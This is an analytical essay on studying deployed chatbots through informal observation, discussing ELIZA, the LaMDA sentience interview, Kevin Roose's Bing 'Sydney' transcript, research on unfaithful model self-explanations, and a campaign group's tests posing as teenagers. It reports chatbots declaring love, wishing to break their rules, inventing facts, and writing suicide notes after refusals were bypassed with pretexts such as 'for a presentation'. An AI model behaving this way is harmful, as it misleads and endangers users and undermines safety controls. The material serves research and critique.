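# Informal observation of deployed chatbots as a method of social research

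## What informal observation of chatbots is, and what it is compared with

Informal observation of chatbots means learning what a conversational AI product does from conversations that follow no fixed test set or scoring procedure. The observer talks to the chatbot, collects other people's conversations with it, or watches people use it. Sociologists, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users all do this. The people who build AI systems have mostly relied on formal evaluation, which uses fixed inputs, a scoring rule and a procedure that others can repeat. A benchmark is a formal evaluation shared by many groups.

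### One odd answer

In 2023 two researchers at Daugavpils University in Latvia asked ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released at the end of 2022, three questions about "artificial sociality". The term refers to communication networks in which AI tools take part alongside people. *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Sociality* (Menshikov, Komarova and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT gave a satisfactory answer about who had coined the term only on the third attempt, after the researchers had supplied the name. It credited a famous Latvian mathematician with several articles on sociological subjects when asked about Latvian sociologists' work in the field. When the researchers objected, ChatGPT replied that it could not identify its sources and recommended checking elsewhere.

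Oddities like this usually reach the public as screenshots. Suppose the pair had posted a screenshot of the answer about the mathematician. If it were genuine, it would show that ChatGPT produced a false attribution at least once. This is an existence claim, and a single authentic transcript (the recorded text of a conversation) is enough to establish it. Anyone who knows the mathematician's publications could confirm the error. The screenshot would not show how often ChatGPT makes such errors, because that is a prevalence claim and requires a known total of conversations.

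Drawing on their own experience and on other commentators, Menshikov and colleagues suppose that every beginner will pass through euphoria, disappointment and then constructive cooperation, provided the person can assess the chatbot's output critically. The experience of two academics, aged 77 and 48, is weak evidence for a claim about every beginner. The claim is also hard to refute, because anyone who never reaches the cooperative stage can be dismissed as uncritical.

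Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, made the same distinction for an older technology. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders put suggestive thumbnails on their videos and marked them as responses to popular news clips, so that the site's recommender would show them next. One viewer might see such a recommendation for any number of reasons, and it becomes a public problem only if the pattern is widespread. Sandvig and colleagues accept that individual trial and error catches some harms, and give the example of Edelman, a researcher whose health-related searches on Google always returned Google's own health service first. But a few queries are enough to reveal a hard-coded rule, whereas they reveal less about a chatbot because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

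### The chatbot and the model inside it

The screenshot also does not show what produced the error. A chatbot is the whole product the public uses, and the model is the trained language model, one of several parts in that product.

A typical chatbot product produces a reply in several steps. Software first assembles the text that the model will read. This text begins with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and, if the product has a memory feature, notes from previous conversations. It also includes results from any tools the product has, such as web search. Some products then send easy questions to a small, cheap model and harder ones to a larger one. The chosen model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same question can get different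 answers. Finally, filters may block or replace the reply before the user sees it. The provider can change any of these steps without announcing it.

"ChatGPT invented an article" is a claim about a product. To make it a claim about the model, a researcher has to rule out a bad search result, a note in memory or an instruction in the system prompt as the cause. This is often impossible from the chat interface (the website or app through which people talk to a chatbot).

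Researchers who want more control use the API, the programming interface through which software sends text to a model without most of the product around it. There they can write their own system prompt, pick a dated version of the model and repeat a question a thousand times. But they are no longer observing the product the public uses, and the two can behave differently. This affects ecological validity, meaning how far behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in ordinary use. Conversations in the chat interface have an advantage in this respect, but they can still differ from ordinary use, as when two academics question ChatGPT about artificial sociality.

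The same instructions can produce quite different behaviour when the underlying model changes, as Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They had built an automated interviewer on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shortly before fieldwork, OpenAI released GPT-5, and in pre-tests the interviewer became markedly worse with the new model. It lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews ran far too long. The team had tuned its prompts to the older model, so the result is little guide to which model is better in general. Because they worked through the API, they noticed the change and could stay with a version from November 2024. A person using a chat interface may not be told of such a change or be able to keep the older model, which makes a transcript without a date hard to use. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *Auditing Algorithms*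 that what algorithms show people is generally difficult to study because the content keeps changing and does not last.

### Three uses of chatbots in social research

Social researchers use chatbots for three quite separate purposes, and it is easy to mix them up because all of them produce transcripts.

A researcher can study the chatbot itself, as the Latvian pair did, to learn what it does, to whom and in what circumstances.

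A chatbot can also interview people. Wuttke and colleagues had their system interview 571 respondents in Germany about migration policy, some by voice and some by typing, and followed the interview with a standard questionnaire. They were studying public opinion, so the interviewer's conduct mattered to them because it affected how accurately they could measure that opinion.

Some researchers and companies also propose replacing human respondents with a model that plays them, which is cheaper and faster. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to try this on their own material. Each brought an anonymised transcript from a recent interview study, wrote a system prompt describing a participant, and spent 30 to 45 minutes interviewing OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo through the API. The sessions produced 179 turns of conversation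 under 44 different system prompts.

At first the answers impressed many of the researchers. Henri (all the names are pseudonyms), who studies older adults, recognised the complaint that people in care homes have little say over their routines. The researchers' doubts grew after several turns. Elliot, who studies workers' views of AI, found that the model mixed an invented worker's perspective with benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Esme compared the model to an improvising comedian who has to agree with every line, whereas her human participants contradict her all the time. This tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is known in the literature as sycophancy.

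Kapania and colleagues group the objections to interviewing models in place of people into six kinds. The answers lack the concrete detail of lived experience. Nobody can tell whose standpoint they reflect. The researcher's expectations influence the results more, because she now shapes the participant's answers as well as the questions. Real people lose the chance to consent, refuse or disagree, communities' own views are left out, and the practice may discredit qualitative research as a whole. A better model might give more detailed answers, and the first objection may already be out of date, but the problem of consent would remain because no model can agree to an interview on behalf of the people whose posts it was trained on.

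The sample is limited. Sixteen of the 19 participants were academics, the team recruited partly through social media and its own contacts, and people who interview for a living have a stake in the answer. But the structural objections don't depend on how many people hold them.

Using a chatbot as a stand-in for people differs from studying the chatbot itself in what counts as an error. Cameron, who studies perceptions of algorithmic decisions, first had the model play an 18-year-old Latina from Southeast Texas, on a low income and newly admitted to an Ivy League university. Then she removed nearly all the details and asked for an applicant admitted to an Ivy League university. The model described this second applicant as having prepared early, with ample resources and a supportive family. In Cameron's reading, its answers for the Latina student presented her community in terms of what it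 lacked. That makes the answers unreliable as evidence about students, but it is a finding about GPT-4-turbo, although two prompts show only that the model can respond this way. Three of the 19 (Alice, Amir and Nico) already saw language models mainly as a way to study language models before they used the tool.

One of the difficulties also applies to chatbots, because anyone who observes a chatbot by talking to it writes half of the transcript and can influence the replies. Daria, who interviews ride-hailing drivers, noticed the model picking up the slant of her wording when she changed "transparency concerns" to a neutral phrase about information in the app.

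### Where the idea of studying machines this way comes from

Steve Woolgar wrote *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) when AI largely meant expert systems, programs that encode specialists' rules. He surveyed discussions of AI and found a restricted view of what sociologists could contribute and a marked rhetoric of progress. He suggested that one of the more important options was to use AI to re-examine sociology's central axiom, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour. He was challenging sociology's foundations more than planning fieldwork on machines.

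The US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to study discrimination. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs that differ only in the name at the top, say Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing something similar to internet platforms, and "audit" has since come to mean a planned outside test of a deployed system whose inner workings the tester cannot see. Sandvig and colleagues compared five designs: reading the code, collecting users' own accounts or records, sending repeated automated queries, running programs that pose as users, and recruiting people to act as users. They thought reading the code was unpromising even with full disclosure, because these programs are usually too complex for anyone to tell from the code what they will do. They favoured recruiting many people, and thought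 a few research assistants testing by hand would not produce enough data to detect a significant problem. This is a serious objection to informal observation from researchers who advocate outside testing.

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, made the broader case for a science that observes machines the way biologists observe animals, in the environments where they operate. At the time, they wrote, the scientists who studied AI systems were mostly the ones who had built them, and they rarely had formal training in sampling or in drawing causal conclusions from observation. Benchmarks helped these scientists improve performance but were a poor way to find out what a system does across many settings. Outsiders could often see only inputs and outputs. Rahwan and colleagues want randomised experiments and population statistics at the centre of the field, so the paper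 gives little support to the looser methods that sociologists sometimes take it to permit.

The sociology of testing complicates the other side of the comparison, formal testing. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, trace the field to work of the 1980s and 1990s, including Trevor Pinch's idea that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. They discuss at length Donald MacKenzie's study of American missile testing, in which he argued that logic and reality alone cannot explain why people accept a test result as fact. Accredited practitioners also have to agree on what counts as an adequate test. The same applies to a benchmark score, since somebody chose the questions and decided what a good answer looks like. Marres and Stark add that testing has moved out of the laboratory and now deliberately alters the social settings in which it takes place. They wrote before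 ChatGPT existed, but their description fits rather well a product that its provider keeps revising while the public uses it. Such a product makes the boundary between "test" and "ordinary use" less clear than the definitions suggest.

### What "independent" means

A study of a chatbot can be independent of the company that provides it in its funding, its access to data, and its freedom to publish without permission. People call a study independent when it comes from outside the company, but such a study may be independent in only some of these ways. For example, a university team that analyses conversation logs chosen by the provider may take no money from it and still depend on it for all its evidence.

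Sandvig and colleagues worried most about permission. They expected organised corporate opposition to audits, especially from companies with something to hide. On their reading of the law in 2014, automated queries and fake accounts risked breaching both the platforms' terms of service and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some scholarly associations held that researchers must not violate terms of service, so certain results might be unpublishable in some venues even if they were correct. A company might consent to an audit for good publicity. Netflix, for instance, apparently raised no objection when a journalist at *The Atlantic* catalogued its 76,897 film micro-genres. But if companies mostly consent when they expect to look good, audits done with permission will make the industry look better than it is.

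By these standards informal observation does well. A person with an ordinary account can talk to the chatbot, keep the transcript and publish it the same afternoon. But usually only the provider knows how many conversations took place in total. An outsider who wants to claim how common a behaviour is across all use therefore generally needs help from the provider, which has the most to lose from the answer. Methods of studying a chatbot's conduct differ in whether the researcher knows this total and in who starts the conversation.

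| Kind of study | Who starts the conversation | Is the total number of conversations known? |
|---|---|---|
| Single published dialogue | The writer who publishes it | Seldom to the reader, who sees only what the writer chose |
| Test by a researcher or journalist posing as an ordinary user | The tester, following a plan or an invented profile | Yes, if the tester reports every attempt |
| Conversations that users post in public | Ordinary users | No |
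| Conversation logs from large groups of users | Ordinary users | Yes for the collection, seldom for all use of the product |
| Close study of how people talk with chatbots | Participants whom a researcher watches or interviews | Yes, for a small group |
| Formal evaluation | The evaluator, with fixed inputs | Yes, by design |

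## Single published dialogues and what a chatbot says about itself

Published conversations are the oldest kind of evidence about chatbots. They date back to the first chatbot, and their form has hardly changed. A person talks to the machine and chooses a conversation to publish, and readers judge from the text what sort of machine produced it.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes what he called a typical conversation, in which a user types that her boyfriend made her come there and that she is unhappy, and the program replies roughly as a psychotherapist might. He then explained how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop being impressed by it.

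ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords listed in a script. The script ranked the keywords and gave each one templates for cutting a sentence into parts and rules for building a reply from them. The highest-ranked keyword in the sentence determined which templates and rules the program used. Weizenbaum's example is "It seems that you hate me". One template matches "you", then any number of words, then "me", and cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule drops the opening and puts the third part into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program also replaced "my" with "your" and "I" with "you". It would have handled any other verb the same way, because none of these steps depends on what "hate" means.

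If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. It does the latter at the end of the printed conversation, when the user types only "Bullies" and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. This reads like the most perceptive question in the exchange. Judging by the script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, ELIZA asked it because it found no keyword in "Bullies" and fell back on a stored sentence.

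Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a therapist's manner because a psychiatrist who hears about a long boat ride can reply "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume the remark has a purpose, whereas a friend hearing the same reply would suspect ignorance. He argued that users supply the knowledge and insight they find in the replies, and defend that impression until the contradictions become too many. Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He concluded that a program's ability to keep a conversation going is a poor test of understanding, and that a better test is whether it can draw valid conclusions from what people tell it. He also proposed following up with experiments in which researchers would make the program worse by controlled steps and record when people stopped believing in it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) added that how much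 understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely.

Weizenbaum's best-known conclusion came from watching people use ELIZA. His secretary, who had seen him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some of his colleagues, meanwhile, were predicting cheap automated therapy for everyone. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, ELIZA's reception made him an early sceptic of AI, who held that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom.

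The story about the secretary is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Someone about to type something personal may want her employer out of the room whatever she believes about the machine, so her request for privacy need not be "delusional", as Weizenbaum interpreted it.

In the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), David Berry reports finding several versions of the printed conversation in the archives and in print. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not appear. By 1966 she hopes to get along with her mother. Berry also found hand-edited records and thinks it likely that Weizenbaum drew on more than one conversation, so the "young lady" may be a composite. Later writers have often confused her with the secretary.

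This does little harm in ELIZA's case, because Weizenbaum published the script, and anyone can use it to trace by hand why the program printed a given line. Readers of later dialogues have had no script to check, so they have had to rely much more on the edited text.

### Nine conversations with LaMDA

In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine's job was to test LaMDA, a chatbot then in use inside Google, for prejudice. He questioned it about religions, among other things. He told NPR (2022) that he then carried on for his own edification, "and then one day it told me it had a soul". He published a dialogue, which spread quickly. Google put him on paid leave and later dismissed him.

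The public version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) describes the text as an interview that Lemoine and a collaborator conducted over "several distinct chat sessions". According to a longer note on method in the internal version, Lemoine had four conversations with LaMDA on 28 March 2022, and the collaborator had five on 30 March. The published interview is therefore an edit of nine conversations. It reads as if two people and a chatbot were talking in one sitting, and near the beginning Lemoine even refers to "the three of us", but the two people talked to LaMDA on different days.

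The interviewers cut the text for length and reordered some questions and answers. They also reworded some of their own prompts, usually where they had joined one conversation to another, and labelled eighteen prompts "edited". They say they left LaMDA's replies word for word, except that they sometimes merged several replies into one when they had prompted it with "continue" or "go on".

Leaving a chatbot's replies unedited protects less than it seems to, because each reply depends on everything that came before it in the conversation. If an editor moves a reply or rewrites the question above it, the words are still authentic, but the reader can no longer tell what they were a reply to. Lemoine disclosed these kinds of edits, and he gave colleagues links to the raw conversations and the times at which to look for them in Google's logs. This let his colleagues check the editing, but members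 of the public who had only the interview could not.

The wording of the questions matters more than the editing of the transcript. Early on, Lemoine tells LaMDA that he is "generally assuming" it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA replies "Absolutely" and adds that it is a person. The question assumes that LaMDA is sentient and asks only whether it wants more people to know. This is also one of the eighteen edited prompts, so the interview doesn't show what Lemoine first typed. The collaborator next asks about the nature of LaMDA's consciousness, and Lemoine asks what they could discuss to show off its version of sentience. Later he tells it that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person. At another point he suggests assuming that some of its feelings are the same as human ones, and asks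 about others that humans lack.

A few of his questions do challenge the idea that LaMDA is sentient. He asks whether he might be projecting, and whether LaMDA might be producing words without understanding them. But he asks these after LaMDA has accepted the role of a sentient being, and it answers him in that role, as it would a doubter. Nobody asks it to argue that it is not sentient.

Some of LaMDA's statements about itself are plainly false. It says that it enjoys spending time with friends and family, and that it sits quietly every day to meditate. Lemoine remarks that LaMDA often claims to have done things it cannot have done, such as being in a classroom, and asks about it. LaMDA replies that it was trying to empathise. The interview never resolves the difficulty this raises. If a claim about a classroom is a conversational gesture, readers need a reason to take a claim about a soul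 differently, since both come from the same source in the same tone.

Nitasha Tiku, who profiled Lemoine for *The Washington Post* in June 2022, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered no and described itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had supposed that she wanted a robot. He may well be right, but his explanation gives just as much reason to doubt his own transcript, since he had treated LaMDA like a person throughout. His document also records that LaMDA's "personas" varied from one conversation to the next.

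ZDNet's *Sentient?* annotated the roughly 5,000-word transcript and found LaMDA much like a typical chatbot. The dialogue does show that in March 2022 LaMDA could claim personhood fluently and at length when the people talking to it assumed it was a person, which was news to most readers at the time. It doesn't show whether LaMDA was sentient, because either a sentient or a non-sentient system could have produced the same text.

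### Two hours with Bing

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, wrote that he had rolled his eyes at Lemoine's credulity. On 14 February 2023 he spent more than two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on OpenAI technology and was open only to a small group of testers. Roose (2023) reported in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that it had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper printed the whole transcript, typing errors included, and removed only some annotations containing web links, which makes it a much better document than the LaMDA interview. The transcript runs to about 10,000 words, by Roose's account to The Ringer (2023), and contains 61 messages from him.

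Because the transcript is complete, readers can see where Roose steered the conversation. His first fourteen messages are fairly mild, though several invite the chatbot to discuss feelings, for example by asking what stresses it. In the fifteenth, he introduces Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed traits, and asks what the chatbot's is like. It replies that it doesn't know whether it has one. In the sixteenth, he asks it to try to tap into that self and be as unfiltered as possible. The reply is the famous passage about being tired of its rules and wanting to be alive. It opens with a warning that "this is not the real me" and that this is an experiment. Roose's column quotes the passage and keeps the "if" before it, but omits the warning.

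He then asks for examples of destructive acts, and a safety filter deletes the answer. He asks again in the twenty-fourth message, this time as a hypothetical that breaks no rules, and gets a list. In the twenty-fifth he asks for something darker and more extreme, and the filter deletes that answer too. When the chatbot asks to change the subject, he asks it "as a friend" to keep going, and it calls him pushy and manipulative. He apologises and asks whether they can be friends. In the forty-second message he tells it that he trusts and likes it. It offers to tell him a secret, and he asks for one it has never told anyone. The chatbot declares its love in reply to his forty-fourth message.

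Roose writes that the chatbot's declaration of love came out of nowhere. He had indeed said nothing romantic, but by then he had spent about seventeen messages on friendship, trust and confidences. As part of the same secret, the chatbot told him its name was really Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name. In the *Ringer* interview, he describes the chatbot as having revealed this to him, but he had typed the name himself in his third message, since people had already published it online.

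The rest of the conversation is harder to attribute to his questions. He said he was happily married and tried to change the subject to films, programming languages and the chatbot's new responsibilities, but it kept returning to love. When he asked it to go back to search mode, it helped him choose a rake, but two messages later it was writing about love again. If a user tries to leave a topic and can't, the product has a fault, regardless of who raised the topic.

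Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the next day that he did not know why the chatbot had behaved this way. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed, and said the company might experiment with limits on length. On 17 February, the day after the column appeared, Microsoft announced a cap of five turns per session and fifty per day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. The five-turn limit would have ended Roose's conversation before it reached the shadow self. Microsoft loosened the cap within days.

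Microsoft reported in the same announcement that only about 1 per cent of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages, a figure no outsider could have produced. Roose's conversation was therefore among the longest 1 per cent or so. He had acknowledged that most people would use Bing for homework and shopping. Neither his column nor Microsoft's figure shows how often long conversations went wrong.

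### Why one dialogue misleads

An interviewer's question can supply the premise of a chatbot's answer. In his seventh message, Roose asked Bing's chatbot whether there were any rules it wished it could change, and it said no, because the Bing team knew best. In its reply about the shadow self, it suggested that this self might be the part that wished to change its rules. Roose repeated the suggestion and asked for more, and the chatbot then said it wanted to change its rules and break them. A reader who saw only one of these exchanges would think the chatbot either contented or rebellious, depending on whether it was the first or the last.

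The chatbot came up with names for Microsoft's staff in the same way. It first replied that it didn't know the lower-level employees well and that they were not its friends. When Roose asked for some of their names anyway, it gave Alice, Bob and Carol, then added surnames and funny stories about each of them when he asked for more. He pointed out that he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, and it said that they used false names with it for security. Roose's first request presupposed that there were names to give, and each later question presupposed that the previous answer was true.

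A model also tends to continue a role once the conversation has established one. It is trained to predict how text continues, and a text in which one speaker has a secret, lonely inner life usually continues in the same way. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the Bing transcript to improvised comedy, where actors accept whatever premise their partner offers and build on it. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's book and ChatGPT, suggests that this ability to create personas probably led OpenAI to choose a chat format.

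Part of the chatbot's role was set before Roose typed anything. McGregor reprints the system prompt, as it had circulated online, in which Microsoft told the chatbot that it was called Sydney, that it must not disclose the name, and that its replies should be entertaining and engaging. A character with a concealed name suits a conversation about secrets. McGregor also claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet can explain every reply in the transcript. The last explanation is too broad, because almost any reply resembles something that somebody once wrote online. It shows how such a conversation is possible but does little to explain why this one took the turn it did.

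Each reply also becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one. If *s* is the system prompt, *u₁*, *u₂* and so on are the user's messages, and *r₁*, *r₂* and so on are the chatbot's replies, then the tenth reply is a draw from the probabilities P(*r₁₀* | *s*, *u₁*, *r₁*, …, *u₉*, *r₉*, *u₁₀*), where everything to the right of the bar is fixed. An odd early reply, which may have been partly chance, therefore affects the probabilities of every later reply.

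In the Bing transcript, the chatbot's earlier replies carried over into later ones. In his eighth message Roose asked it to imagine one new ability, and it gave a harmless answer, seeing images and videos. Seven messages later it offered the wish to see images as a possible sign of its shadow self, and in its next reply it listed that wish among its suppressed desires, alongside wanting to be free. It also repeated its wording. Of the eighteen replies from its declaration of love to the end, fifteen contain the same three questions in the same order, asking whether Roose believes, trusts and likes it. The 61 exchanges are therefore closer to one observation of a particular conversation than to 61 independent observations.

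Finally, people choose which conversations to publish. A person can restart a chatbot repeatedly, rewording the opening each time, and publish the attempt that worked. Roose gives no sign of having done this, but selection still affected what was published. A week earlier he had tested the new Bing and written that it had replaced Google for him. He says that he and most other journalists met the helpful version in those first tests, but it was the strange conversation that reached the front page. Rare behaviour will turn up somewhere if enough people are trying, and newspapers have little reason to print the other conversations.

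### Three wordings of one question

The simplest protection against a leading question is to ask it in more than one way. The following example is invented, including its answers and numbers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot complains about its rules. The neutral wording is "What, if anything, would you say about the rules you work under?" The leading wording is "It must be frustrating to work under so many rules. What is that like?" The reversed wording is "It must be a relief to have such clear rules. What is that like?" She asks each in a new conversation with the memory feature switched off, because a chatbot that has just answered one version tends to give a consistent answer to the next.

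| Neutral wording | Leading wording | Reversed wording | What the pattern would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | Complaint | Praise for the rules | The answers follow the premise of the question. A published complaint is evidence about the question. |
| Complaint | Complaint | Complaint | The chatbot tends to complain whatever the wording. This is a finding about its conduct. |
| No complaint | No complaint | Neither complaint nor praise | The chatbot holds to one position under pressure from both sides, perhaps because its training or its system prompt supplies that position. |
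| No complaint | Complaint | No praise | The chatbot accepts one premise and resists the other, so something in the product leans towards complaint when invited. |

She needs several answers to each wording, because the same question can get different answers. Suppose she tries each wording in twenty new conversations and gets one complaint with the neutral wording, seventeen with the leading one and none with the reversed one. The wording accounts for nearly all of the complaints. Someone who had asked only the leading question, once, would probably have got a complaint and might have published it in good faith.

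The pattern in the second row is the strongest result available here, but it is only evidence about what the chatbot says. A chatbot that complains under all three wordings may do so because its developers trained it on novels about unhappy robots. The test can distinguish a stable tendency from a response that repeats the wording of the question, but it doesn't show where the tendency comes from.

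### Asking a chatbot why it did something

After the filter deleted the second list of destructive fantasies, Roose asked the chatbot why it had stopped answering. It said it had stopped because it felt uncomfortable. According to his note in the transcript, a safety override had replaced the message with a stock sentence. The chatbot's explanation was fluent and fitted the character it was playing, but it named the wrong cause. When the filter acted again later, Roose asked which line had triggered it. The chatbot gave a better answer this time, saying that it didn't know.

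When a chatbot explains something it said, the model produces the explanation in the same way as any other reply. It can often construct a plausible explanation from the transcript and what it has learned about how people account for their behaviour. To test whether it can also draw on a record of what happened inside the model, researchers have begun comparing such explanations with causes they know from other sources.

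The clearest example of a chatbot misdescribing its own workings comes from arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and one working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had evidently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way.

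Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the omissions can't be explained as a story made up afterwards. The design covers only one kind of influence, which may be an unfavourable case if the model has some reason not to mention the hint. Even so, a reader who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the cause in most of these cases.

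Another approach is to ask whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider doesn't. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They measured the probability each model assigned to a sentence and compared it with the model's answer when asked. If a model has special access to its own state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage. This standard is demanding but useful for published dialogues, because a model can describe itself accurately using general knowledge about language models. For example, LaMDA correctly said that it was good at natural language processing, which any engineer at Google could also have said.

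Two other studies found some evidence that models can describe themselves accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats according to randomly generated preferences, including how much weight to give ceiling height. The models never saw the weights written down and could not have worked them out from common sense. When asked afterwards how much each feature had counted, they gave answers that correlated with the true weights, though far from perfectly. Training the models to explain their choices made their answers more accurate.

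In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model could detect changes to its internal activity. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added that pattern while the model was working on something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to notice an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. In a further experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he had also added the matching concept to its earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason. This suggests that the model was checking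 something internal when it answered, and that altering its earlier activity can make the answer wrong.

The most capable models in Lindsey's test did best, and all the models in these five studies are now more than a year old, so the percentages may well be out of date. How much higher percentages would matter for published dialogues depends on the size of the increase. With detection at 20 per cent under the best conditions, a single self-report is unreliable even when the model has real access to its internal states, and nothing in the text of a report shows whether it is accurate. Lindsey could identify the accurate reports because he knew what he had injected, but a person using a chat interface has no comparable information to check a report against.

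The five studies examined models, but the products people talk to can include other software, which even perfect introspection would not reveal to the model. The filter that deleted Bing's answer was a separate piece of software, so the model could not have reported what the filter did unless someone had given it that information. The same holds for a system that sends easy questions to a cheaper model.

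### What a single dialogue is good for

Published dialogues are still useful, because an authentic transcript proves that a chatbot can behave in a certain way, and sometimes that is important to know. Roose's transcript showed that Microsoft's search engine could tell a married man he did not love his wife, which a manager at the company might have thought impossible before February 2023. It doesn't matter here that Roose pushed the chatbot, because the product was meant to withstand pushing, and his prompts were ordinary English that any curious user might have typed. Scott told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott had an interest in presenting an embarrassment as part of the plan, but an evaluator with a fixed list of short questions would indeed have missed a fault that appeared at the forty-fourth message.

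Other people's reports also made Roose's more credible. He mentions testers who had argued with the chatbot or been threatened by it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing came out. Roose's conversation was therefore unlikely to be an isolated case. Anyone who looked could have found the earlier complaints, yet the behaviour was still there when Roose, a columnist with access to a newspaper's front page, came across it. The speed of Microsoft's response may owe as much to where the transcript appeared as to what was in it.

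A published dialogue is most useful when it raises a question that someone can test. Scott attributed the chatbot's behavior mainly to the length of the conversation, while Roose wondered whether his questions about dark fantasies had set the tone. The transcript doesn't show which explanation is right, because the conversation was both long and dark. Someone could test them by holding long and short conversations about a shadow self and about garden tools, with several attempts at each. If length was to blame, the chatbot should also start to go astray after forty messages about garden tools. Microsoft's cap limited the length of conversations but not their subject matter, so it would have been a full remedy only if Scott was right.

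## Tests by researchers and journalists posing as ordinary users

Unlike Roose, who talked to Bing's chatbot as himself, researchers and journalists who pose as ordinary users start with a written profile, such as a lonely 13-year-old, and open an account with that age. Then they talk to the chatbot in character, following a list of prompts or improvising. Afterwards somebody codes the replies, sorting them by a written rule into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless", and calculates the share that were harmful. That share covers only the tester's own conversations, and the tester's choices at each step can raise or lower it.

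### Three invented teenagers on ChatGPT

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that lobbies for regulation of online platforms, invented three 13-year-olds: Bridget, who is depressed and has thoughts of suicide; Sophie, who is fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They opened a free ChatGPT account and wrote 20 prompts for each profile.

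The researchers recorded their screens for up to two hours per profile while they worked through the list. They accepted ChatGPT's suggestions when they thought these might lead to new harmful content. When it refused a request, they tried saying it was "for a presentation" or "for a friend". They counted an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and by that definition ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. It wrote goodbye notes from Bridget to her parents, siblings and friends.

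The best-known figure, 53 per cent, comes from a separate exercise. The researchers sent each of the same 60 prompts 20 times through the API to a version of GPT-4o and labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. They did not use teenage accounts for this, and only one of the prompts states an age. The press easily confused the two exercises. Vilcarino (2025), in *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*, wrote that the 1,200 responses came from the case studies with the fake teenagers.

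A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The Center doesn't report inter-rater agreement (how often two people scoring the same transcripts independently give the same scores), so readers can't tell how much the definition left to judgement.

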